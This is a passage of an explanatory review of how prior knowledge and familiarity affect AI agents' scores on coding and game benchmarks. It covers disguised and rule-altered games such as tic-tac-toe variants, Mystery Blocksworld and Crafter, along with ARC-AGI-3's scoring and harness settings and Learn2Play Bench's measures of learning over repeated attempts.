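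Newer models still use outdated libraries. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, on 300 coding tasks. With ordinary prompting, each model produced between 49 and 102 cases of deprecated libraries. A system that retrieved current documentation and checked the code reduced this to between 31 and 48.

Sometimes the older version of a library is the right one because a company's code depends on it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for a specified version of a library. According to Ashik and colleagues, the best models solved only 48–51% of its problems. In one example, a coding assistant that could search the web still failed to calculate a standard mathematical function using the library calls available in the specified version.

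### Invented details

Models also invent functions, parameters and whole libraries. In the study of library updates, invented functions were a common reason for failing to adopt a change, and invented behaviour accounted for 16% of the failures when code ran. Similarly, in the FlashAdventure quiz, GPT-4o remembered a newspaper from a Sherlock Holmes game but made up a shop that sold it.

Partial knowledge could make such inventions more convincing. Suppose a model knows that a library has functions called `read_csv` and `read_json`, and needs to open another type of file. It may guess a name that follows the same pattern. The guess will often be right, but a wrong one will look just as plausible. A model with no knowledge of the library would have less to base a guess on and might be more likely to open the documentation, though it could also invent a name.

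### Evidence that strong agents cope

Some developers find that unfamiliar tools are no longer much of a problem. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison recommended choosing established libraries, partly because models were more likely to be able to use them. Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, doubted that this was still necessary. Willison was getting excellent results with the brand-new tools Showboat, Rodney and Chartroom by telling agents to read each tool's help text first. Agents also worked well in existing projects that used private or very recent libraries. They read enough of the code to see how it used those libraries, then tested and corrected their own work.

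Running the code is particularly effective against invented functions because, as Willison argued in the earlier post, calling a function that doesn't exist immediately produces an error, which the agent can then fix. Outdated knowledge can be harder to detect. A deprecated function may still work, and the Yeoman generator would not give an error just because the user had asked for something else.

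Differences between the tools may explain why Willison's experience differed from Microsoft's. Willison's tools had distinctive names, no famous predecessors, and instructions that gave the exact commands for reading the help text, while the SharePoint tool had a generic name and a predecessor with ten years of tutorials. Willison also treats the question of which technology models recommend as a separate issue, and cites a study by Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati in which Claude Code strongly preferred certain tools. An agent might therefore be able to use a new tool very well but still not choose it.

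Neither account includes a success rate. Willison is an expert user and built some of the tools tested, so other people's agents may do less well with badly documented software. But the agents in the post are stronger than the models in the study of library updates. The post's explanation also fits the Brainfuck results, where GPT-5.4 did far better once it could test and correct its programs.

### Could a half-known program be harder than an unknown one?

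If wrong memories can lower an agent's score more than ignorance does, an agent won't necessarily score higher on a more popular program. It may know a famous program well enough to recall the right command. In an unknown program, it reads the help page because it has nothing to recall. In a moderately well-known program, it may remember enough to skip the help page but not enough to get the command right, so it could score lower than in the unknown program.

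This is an inference. Testing it would require matched tasks in famous, half-known and unknown programs, which neither AnyAppBench nor EsoLang-Bench included.

Whether the dip appears should depend on how often the agent notices its mistakes. Suppose that a task requires one command, and that an agent that looks up the command finds the right one 70% of the time. That is its success rate in an unknown program. In a half-known program it tries its memory first, which is right 50% of the time. If it notices a fraction *r* of its wrong memories and then looks up the command, its success rate is:

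0.5 + 0.5 × *r* × 0.7

In this invented example, an agent with partial knowledge succeeds 50% of the time if it never notices a mistake and 85% of the time if it notices every one, compared with 70% in the unknown program. Partial knowledge becomes an advantage once the agent notices more than about 57% of its mistakes. Newer agents that test their work may therefore benefit from the same partial knowledge that misled older ones. Knowledge of a related version can also be correct. In AnyAppBench, agents did slightly better in Fossify Calendar than in the app it was based on.

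An evaluator who uses a lesser-known program as a substitute for an unknown one may underestimate general agent skill, because the score also depends on how well the agent avoids acting on false memories. A weak correlation between popularity and scores wouldn't show that prior knowledge has little effect, since gains in some programs could offset losses in others. Closed-book quizzes would be more useful if evaluators counted confident wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. If two models each get half the questions right, the one that answers "I don't know" to the rest is more likely to open the help page than the one that answers them confidently and wrongly.

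## Disguising a known game or changing its rules

Telling an agent to forget a game is unreliable, as Fable 5's notes about Oak's Parcel showed. An evaluator can instead change the game itself. One way is to disguise it by changing its names or appearance but not its structure, which removes cues that would help the agent recall what it learned. Another is to change the rules while leaving the appearance alone, so that anything the agent recalls may be wrong.

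A lower score on a disguised game suggests that the agent was relying on recall. A lower score after a rule change may also mean that the agent kept acting as if the old rules applied. But either change may have lowered the score by making the game harder.

### Tic-tac-toe as a number game

Two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, and nobody can choose a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, as a magic square makes clear:

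```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Choosing 5 is therefore the same as taking the centre. A player who holds 2 and 7 is threatening to complete the top row, so the opponent has to take 6.

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested nine models on ordinary tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions of it. The mildest disguise left out the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. The second was the number game, and the third added 5 to every number in that game, so players chose from 6 to 14 and needed a total of 30. The last turned the number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

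Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The researchers counted how often the model chose an optimal move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also checked how often summaries of the model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe. The table shows averages over the nine models.

| Version | Optimal moves, average | Optimal moves, lowest model | Summaries naming tic-tac-toe |
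|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | 95% | 88% | – |
| Name hidden | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Numbers 1 to 9, total 15 | 97% | 89% | 86% |
| Numbers 6 to 14, total 30 | 94% | 78% | 49% |
| River story | 89% | 70% | 66% |

Performance was largely unchanged. Most of the drop in the river story came from two of the smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (from 96% to 70%) and Qwen 3.5 (from 95% to 72%). Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly in all five versions. The pattern was similar for Nim, a game of removing stones from piles, whose disguises included dimming light bulbs. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models' mistakes come mainly from poor reasoning during the game, not from faulty memories of it.

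### When the model sees through the disguise

A disguise is a weak control if the model recognises the game. Once a model recognises the number game as tic-tac-toe, it can place the numbers on a board and use any strategy it has learned for tic-tac-toe. Its score would stay the same even if it relied heavily on recall. The recognition rates are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a game without naming it.

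Rada and Lisý accept this and point to cases where models rarely recognised the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries when the numbers ran from 6 to 14, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. The river story is less favourable to their argument. The two models whose play got much worse there also recognised the game least often, at 19% and 44%. The pattern may be a coincidence, since GPT-5 nano recognised the game almost as rarely (48%) and lost only 4 points, but it is what one would expect if recall helped.

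Unchanged performance can also conceal recall when a game is easy enough to work out. A model might remember the right reply in tic-tac-toe, calculate it in the number game, and make the same move both times. An evaluator who compares only scores would miss the difference, but it would show up in the length of the output. Depending on the model, output per move was 1.5 to 4.4 times as long in the river story as in the ordinary game. Some of the extra output was probably translation of the story, but an agent with a tight output limit might have lost games because of the added length. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they renamed code.

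Models may also have prior knowledge of the disguised version. The number game is based on the magic square, a famous puzzle, and the models played it slightly better than ordinary tic-tac-toe. Adding 5 to every number disguises the game better because it also breaks the association with magic squares.

There is one hint of recall in ordinary tic-tac-toe. GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 of its 100 games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one, mainly because it made more illegal or unreadable moves. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that are rarer in training data. But the other models did not show this pattern.

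### Mystery Blocksworld

Planning researchers have disguised problems for years. In Blocksworld, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but gives everything a misleading name. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses twenty naming schemes. In the first, the four actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". Others use gibberish, such as "tltezi".

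Older models failed when the names were changed. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and none of the renamed ones. Newer models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and replaced every name with a random string.

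| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often saw through this disguise too. In its reasoning, it consistently identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but never the other four. With the disguise, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If recognition had been raising its score, the loss should have been larger in the second group, but it was seven problems in both. The numbers are small and the domains differ in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence against recall than the small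 overall drop. As with tic-tac-toe, the disguised problems took more effort, and Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached its length limit.

Even a clean renaming experiment is hard to interpret, because names do more than prompt recall. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 27 with the ordinary names and 16 when all the names were meaningless. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the words, but that explanation combines two effects. The word "stack" may remind a model of Blocksworld problems it has seen, but it also tells any reader of English what the action does, so even someone who had never heard of Blocksworld would find a meaningless name like "tltezi"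 harder.

A more thorough disguise replaces the whole description. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract puzzle about changing the links in a graph, with no blocks or towers. Gemini 3 Pro could still find the shortest possible plans. In one test, it began to fail occasionally on the graph version at about 90 target blocks, whereas it solved ordinary problems with more than 100. In another, it made mistakes earlier in the graph version, but also solved some graph problems much larger than those at which it became unreliable in the ordinary version. Bohnet and colleagues note that the earlier failures may reflect how rarely the problem is presented this way.

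### Checking well-known video games

Evaluators can also look for signs of memorisation before deciding whether to change a game. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) does this for two of its six well-known games. For Super Mario Bros, the researchers shuffled frames from the first level and asked models to put them in order. Only a few models did moderately well, and those models did not consistently play the game better, so the game scores probably didn't depend on having memorised the order of scenes.

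That check barely tests for domain familiarity. The researchers deliberately disregarded knowledge such as the fact that a question-mark block may contain a mushroom, which could help a player without revealing what comes next.

For the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, researchers measured how closely models' output resembled transcripts that fans had put online. Models with more similar output also tended to play better. The researchers then masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason before answering. After these changes, the correlation disappeared, and the rankings matched a separate judgement of the models' reasoning. This is consistent with recall having raised some scores, but the researchers made all three changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered. The original correlation was also strongest in a subset of only six models.

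*lmgame-Bench* treats the risk of contamination as negligible in its other four games, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban, because they have so many possible positions. That is reasonable for contamination, but a model may still have learned strategies from its training data, such as keeping the largest tile in a corner in 2048.

### Rules that contradict what the model remembers

The practice of pairing an ordinary task with an altered one comes from research on language models that were not acting as agents. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed an assumption behind familiar tasks but kept the reasoning similar. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes 11 such tasks, tested on models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

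The models did much worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. The researchers also asked a simple question to check whether a model had understood the new assumption. In base 9, the question might be which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its drop in performance.

*Mars* applies the idea to agents. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, changed the rules of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. There are three kinds of change:

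- **Terrain.** Trees may grow near sand, and lava may be safe to walk on.
- **Survival.** Cows may attack the player, and eating a zombie may improve health.
- **Crafting.** Digging up stone may produce a diamond, and a table may require diamonds instead of wood.

Software checks that the player can still reach every achievement and that the world contains enough of each material. The agent isn't told what has changed and has to find out by playing.

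The table shows the average reward, which is roughly the number of achievements unlocked out of 22, adjusted slightly for health gained and lost. ReAct is a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and Induction from Reflection is Tang and colleagues' own agent, which writes down the rules it infers. Both used a GPT-4 model from January 2024. WALL-E 2.0 is a later agent from the paper of the same name (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). DreamerV3, which is not a language model, learned each world separately from a million steps of practice.

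| What changed | ReAct | Induction from Reflection | WALL-E 2.0 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| Crafting | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and crafting | 4.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Survival and crafting | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

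The language-model agents mostly did worse as more rules changed, and they almost completely failed when all three kinds changed. The scores are too old to judge current agents, but comparing the columns is still useful because DreamerV3 had not been trained on text about cows or diamonds. When survival and crafting both changed, its reward fell by about a sixth, while ReAct's fell by four fifths. That world was evidently not much harder for an agent without prior expectations, at least given a lot of practice. When all three kinds of rule changed, DreamerV3 lost more than half its reward, so greater difficulty probably explains part of the language models' failure.

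Some changes made the game easier. WALL-E 2.0 did better with altered survival rules than in ordinary Crafter. Tang and colleagues found that one agent collected diamonds more often when the crafting rules were altered, because it could then dig them up by hand.

Tang and colleagues also gave ReAct the rules. Its reward barely changed in ordinary Crafter (from 7.7 to 7.9), but rose from 1.5 to 4.9 in the version with changed survival and crafting rules. About half of the original gap between the two versions therefore came from ReAct not having the new rules. The rest may come from difficulty acting on rules that contradict prior knowledge, or from the changed game being harder.

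WALL-E 2.0 turns the rules it learns into code, which overrides the model's prediction when the two disagree. Zhou and colleagues argue that rules written in ordinary language work less reliably when they conflict with a model's prior knowledge. Their agent's higher average reward fits that explanation, but the agent also had other advantages, such as a map of what it had seen.

Recent models still struggle when rules are altered. *SciGame* (2026) has agents discover scientific laws, some real and some invented. Four observations were enough to identify many of the real laws but not the invented ones. On one group of invented laws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9.7% of attempts when it received a fixed set of observations and 16.7% when it could choose its own. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell from 8.3% to 1.4% when it could choose. *SciGame* describes prior knowledge as a burden in these cases.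 But part of the gap between real and invented laws could come from losing the benefit of recall, since an agent that recognises a real law only has to confirm it but must work out an invented one from the data. Evaluators can avoid the comparison with a known original by writing entirely new games with counterintuitive rules, as in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026).

### Three explanations for a drop

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts at a familiar game and 40% after the rules change. Its memories of the game may no longer help, leaving it with only its general skill (lost recall). It may be acting on memories that are now false and doing worse than if it had known nothing (active interference). Or the new version may be harder for any player. All three can happen together.

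Combining a disguise with altered rules helps separate their effects. An evaluator could test an agent under the original and the altered rules, each with familiar names and with made-up ones, such as "blicket" for a cow. The success rates below are invented.

| | Familiar names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 80% | 65% |
| Altered rules | 40% | 60% |

With invented names, the agent can't easily use its memories of the game under either set of rules, so the fall from 65% to 60% shows that the altered rules are slightly harder. The altered game has the same structure whatever its names, so the fall from 60% to 40% when the original names are restored is interference from memories of the original rules. Under the original rules, inventing names lowers the score from 80% to 65%, because the agent can no longer recall the game and the names are harder to understand. In log-odds,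 these three effects are about 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The design depends on the agent not recognising the game under its invented names, so the evaluator has to check the agent's reasoning for signs that it did.

*EvoPlan*, which describes a planning system that combines a language model with conventional planning methods, contains a partial example. With gpt-oss-120b, the system solved 100% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 100% with gibberish names and 76.7% with misleading English words as names. In this case, only the misleading names lowered the score. GPT-4o solved no problems with either set of new names, so its results can't show this difference.

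Comparisons of this kind need paired tasks. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier benchmark asked different questions about real and fictitious material, so the difference in performance could have come from the questions. For each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, they wrote 12 questions and made ten fictitious copies, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Hand-written constraints kept events in order and ensured that totals still added up. The models answered questions about a text rather than acting as agents, but the method would also suit programs.

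All nine models were less accurate on the fictitious copies, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The questions and the reasoning stayed the same, so they can't explain the drop, but the invented names may be slightly harder to read or keep track of.

Tighidet and colleagues tested for interference in two ways. First, they checked how often models' wrong answers about fictitious copies matched the real-world answer. On reasoning questions, only 1.0–3.2% did, so models rarely just repeated a remembered fact. Second, they replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as the rest were. If lost recall were the only cause, accuracy would decline steadily. The dip suggests that mixing real names with false statements about them causes a conflict that doesn't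 arise in a wholly fictitious text. Changing the rules of a familiar game creates the same kind of mixture.

Comparing a task with its altered version can't rule out that the change itself made the task harder. A conventional solver can help check this. The planning programs in Corrêa and colleagues' study ignore names, and they solve exactly as many renamed problems as ordinary ones. This confirms that the logic is the same, but not that the renamed description is equally easy to follow.

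An evaluator could also recruit people who have never played Crafter and randomly assign each of them to the original or the altered rules. If both groups did equally well, greater difficulty would be unlikely to explain an agent's lower score under the altered rules. If people also scored lower under the altered rules, the cause could be either greater difficulty or their prior knowledge, since they would still expect a cow to be food. Giving other players the versions with invented names would separate these two causes, as it does for agents.

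This works less well for tic-tac-toe, because almost every adult knows the game. People and models also find different things hard. Most people struggle to keep track of which numbers add up to 15, but a current model does it easily, so a large drop in human performance on the number game wouldn't show that the model faced the same difficulty.

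## Testing agents on games written for the test

An evaluator who disguises an existing game has to consider whether the model has recognized the original. Writing a new game largely avoids this problem. If no manual, walkthrough or forum thread describes the game, an agent can learn it only by playing, and the ability to do that is close to the definition of general agent skill.

But new games may resemble old ones, they stop being new once they are public, and nobody knows in advance what a good score would be. Evaluators therefore invent the mechanics, leave out the instructions, keep most of the games private, and have people without special experience play them for comparison.

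### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps its games unfamiliar

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the most prominent set of such games, in March 2026. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions (five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell), and nothing changes between turns. At launch, the models' instructions began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explained how to reply. The agent has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

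One public game is known only as LS20, because a descriptive title might hint at how it works. The player carries a symbol to a goal, but the symbol must first match a target. Markers on the map rotate or recolour the symbol. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers assumed only "core knowledge", a few basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that act on purpose. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games and checked that the new games were not too similar to each other. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Automated players then made up to a million random moves to check that luck alone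 would not complete any level after the first.

The foundation published only 25 games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing models through their developers' online services, and another 55 for its annual contest. The withheld games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones. A score on the public games can mean very little. For example, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a purpose-built agent, Tycho, that scores 100% on them.

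The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco to see whether people could learn the games. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them solved every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, and a typical person would not solve them all.

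### Counting actions

For each level, the foundation takes the people who completed it and uses roughly the median of their action counts as the baseline. People who gave up don't count. If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that finishes in 20 scores 100%, and one that takes 40 scores (20/40)², or 25%. The foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline, so the slowest possible success, 100 actions, earns 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one clever shortcut from dominating the average. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives about 132%.)

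Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 33%. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on easy levels doesn't make up for unfinished ones.

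A low total can therefore result from solving games slowly as well as from failing to solve them. An agent that solved every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%.

Counting actions is useful for studying familiarity because new players spend many of their early moves finding out how the game works, and a player who already knew it could skip those moves. For the same reason, an agent that had memorised the games would beat the human baseline, so only scores on withheld games are good evidence of learning.

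The comparison with people isn't quite even. An agent can reason for any length of time between moves, because the score counts only moves. The human players received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened. The human baseline may therefore overstate how many moves people need.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

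When ARC-AGI-3 launched, frontier models could barely play its games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no improvement in May. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* show that scores then rose very quickly.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
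| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off.

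With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. In the standard harness, it took notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. GPT-5.4 had handled Brainfuck similarly, by building tools in a language it knew.

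These results are evidence against a strong version of the argument in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only in domains they know a lot about. GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all of the withheld games in fewer moves than people did, even though it had no text about them, unless some had leaked.

By December, the best models had reached 100% on this benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed the provider adapter to do so. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81%, though the DeepSeek model scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles that involve no exploration.

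Smaller models can do much better in a system designed for the games. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 contest with 72.56%, and the winning entries can all run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Its agents try short sequences of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. But contest entrants build their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weaker evidence of how the underlying models would handle other kinds of unfamiliar programs.

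### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to show that familiarity strongly affected its performance. The model had finished Pokémon FireRed, which is well documented, but scored 7.8% on puzzle games with no written descriptions. An evaluator could easily have concluded that it depended on memory and was poor at learning anything new.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) instead attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. If the model worked out that a marker rotated its symbol, on the next turn it could see only its past moves and some brief notes, and might have to work that out again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model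 lost its record of the early moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. GPT-5.6 Sol with these settings finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

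OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, and it measured the gain on the public games, which are easier. The news site The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is apparently from withheld games, so the comparison favors GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with the settings, GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored on the public games.

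Still, the two settings contain no information about the games, unlike the harnesses that researchers wrote for the foundation after studying some of its games. Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. People also remember their earlier thoughts while they play, so a test without that memory is hardly a fairer comparison with people.

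Such a harness is likely to do more damage in an unfamiliar game than in a famous one. A model that loses its plan in FireRed can partly rebuild it from training, which covered the order of the towns. In an unfamiliar game, the model can learn the rules only from the current session, and the harness discards that information. The harness would therefore widen the performance gap between the two games, and an evaluator might attribute the whole gap to familiarity. This is an inference from how the harness works, because GPT-5.6 Sol played FireRed in a different harness and OpenAI didn't test the settings on a famous game.

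The effect was large for GPT-6 Astra on the withheld games. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it could do. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Even with reasoning turned off, the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The model should have had little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so much of the gain probably came from access to more of the earlier conversation.

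A harness can also change how an agent learns. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the result of each move. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far and can use it to search for a plan. It then carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. On the public games, four combinations of model and reasoning setting scored 1.2–20.2% in the basic harness, 45.4–62.3% in ordinary coding harnesses and 86.1–99.2% in Schema.

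Stopping at the first failed prediction mattered most in a test on the ten hardest public games. Removing that check lowered Opus 4.8's score from 72.9% to 52.4%. In LS20, the model assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, made 42 more moves after its program's first failed prediction, and ran out of energy.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness. Results on the public games can't fully support this conclusion, because the researchers could study those games while building Schema. Their results on two other sets of new games, DiG-bench and MazeBench, are more persuasive because they show that the method also works outside ARC-AGI-3.

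### Learning over repeated attempts

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent learns a game the first time it plays. *Learn2Play Bench* lets an agent play the same game several times and measures how much it improves. Its 20 text games, from researchers at the National University of Singapore, have hidden rules that the agent must discover. Some rules contradict common sense. In *SynergyCorp*, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not.

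The agent gets a goal and a list of available actions, and the game scores each attempt automatically. Most games allow five attempts, and the five hardest allow ten. The researchers ran the full series three times for each agent. They scaled the scores so that 100 is the best known or estimated result, and gave the hard games three times the weight of the others.

Peak is the best score in a series of attempts, averaged over the three series, and mean is the average score over all attempts. Learning gain is the difference in score between the first two and last two attempts in a five-attempt game, or the first three and last three in a ten-attempt game. All the agents in the table ran in the OpenCode harness.

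| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average human player | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The best human result has a higher peak score than Claude Opus 5.5 but a lower mean. *Learn2Play Bench* attributes this to people trying more varied strategies while agents repeat what has worked. In the games that stay the same between attempts, the leading human players varied their play more from one attempt to the next than agents running on Claude Opus 5 did. After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best on their next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents.

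The "best human" combines the results of different students, because the researchers picked the player with the highest peak in each game from the 21 to 30 who played it. They didn't pick the best of each agent's three series in the same way, so the comparison favours people. The average student's peak was 43.6, little more than half of Opus 5.5's. However, only the agents could use code, which let them write programs to work out a game's rules.

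### Why improvement is better evidence of learning

An agent's first score in a new game can depend on guesses based on prior knowledge. In a game about running an inn, a sensible guest policy may earn some points even if the agent discovers none of the hidden rules. Suppose one agent scores 60 on every attempt and another goes from 20 to 60. The first may only be good at guessing, but the second has almost certainly learned something if the change is too large to be luck. Subtracting the early scores from the late ones removes any advantage from prior knowledge that is the same on every attempt.

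A control in the study supports this. One version of the agent forgot each attempt before starting the next, and another received the full record of earlier attempts. With GPT-5 Mini, both versions peaked at 48.7, so the peak score did not distinguish them, but the learning gain was −0.1 without the record and +5.9 with it. With Claude Opus 5, the gains were −5.1 without the record and +11.4 with it. Even without the record, Opus 5 reached a peak of 53.4, higher than the average student's.

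Learning gain also has weaknesses. An agent that works out the rules halfway through its first attempt has less left to gain, so it may appear to learn less than a slower one. This could be why Qwen 3.8 Max has a larger gain than Claude Opus 5.5 but a lower mean. Prior knowledge can also affect the rate of improvement by suggesting which ideas to test. Where the rules contradict common sense, as in the altered worlds of *Mars*, part of the gain may come from abandoning false expectations. Reporting the score for each attempt would show more than any single measure.

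An agent can also improve by memorising a solution without understanding the rule behind it. To test for this, half of the games change their characters, objects or layouts between attempts but keep the rules. The researchers compared these with versions in which nothing changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 points per attempt when nothing changed and 3.51 when the details changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 4.90 and 2.23. In one series of *SynergyCorp*, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

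The same distinction matters in software. An agent that has learned to click the third item in a menu will fail when an update moves the command, but one that has learned what the command does can look for it.

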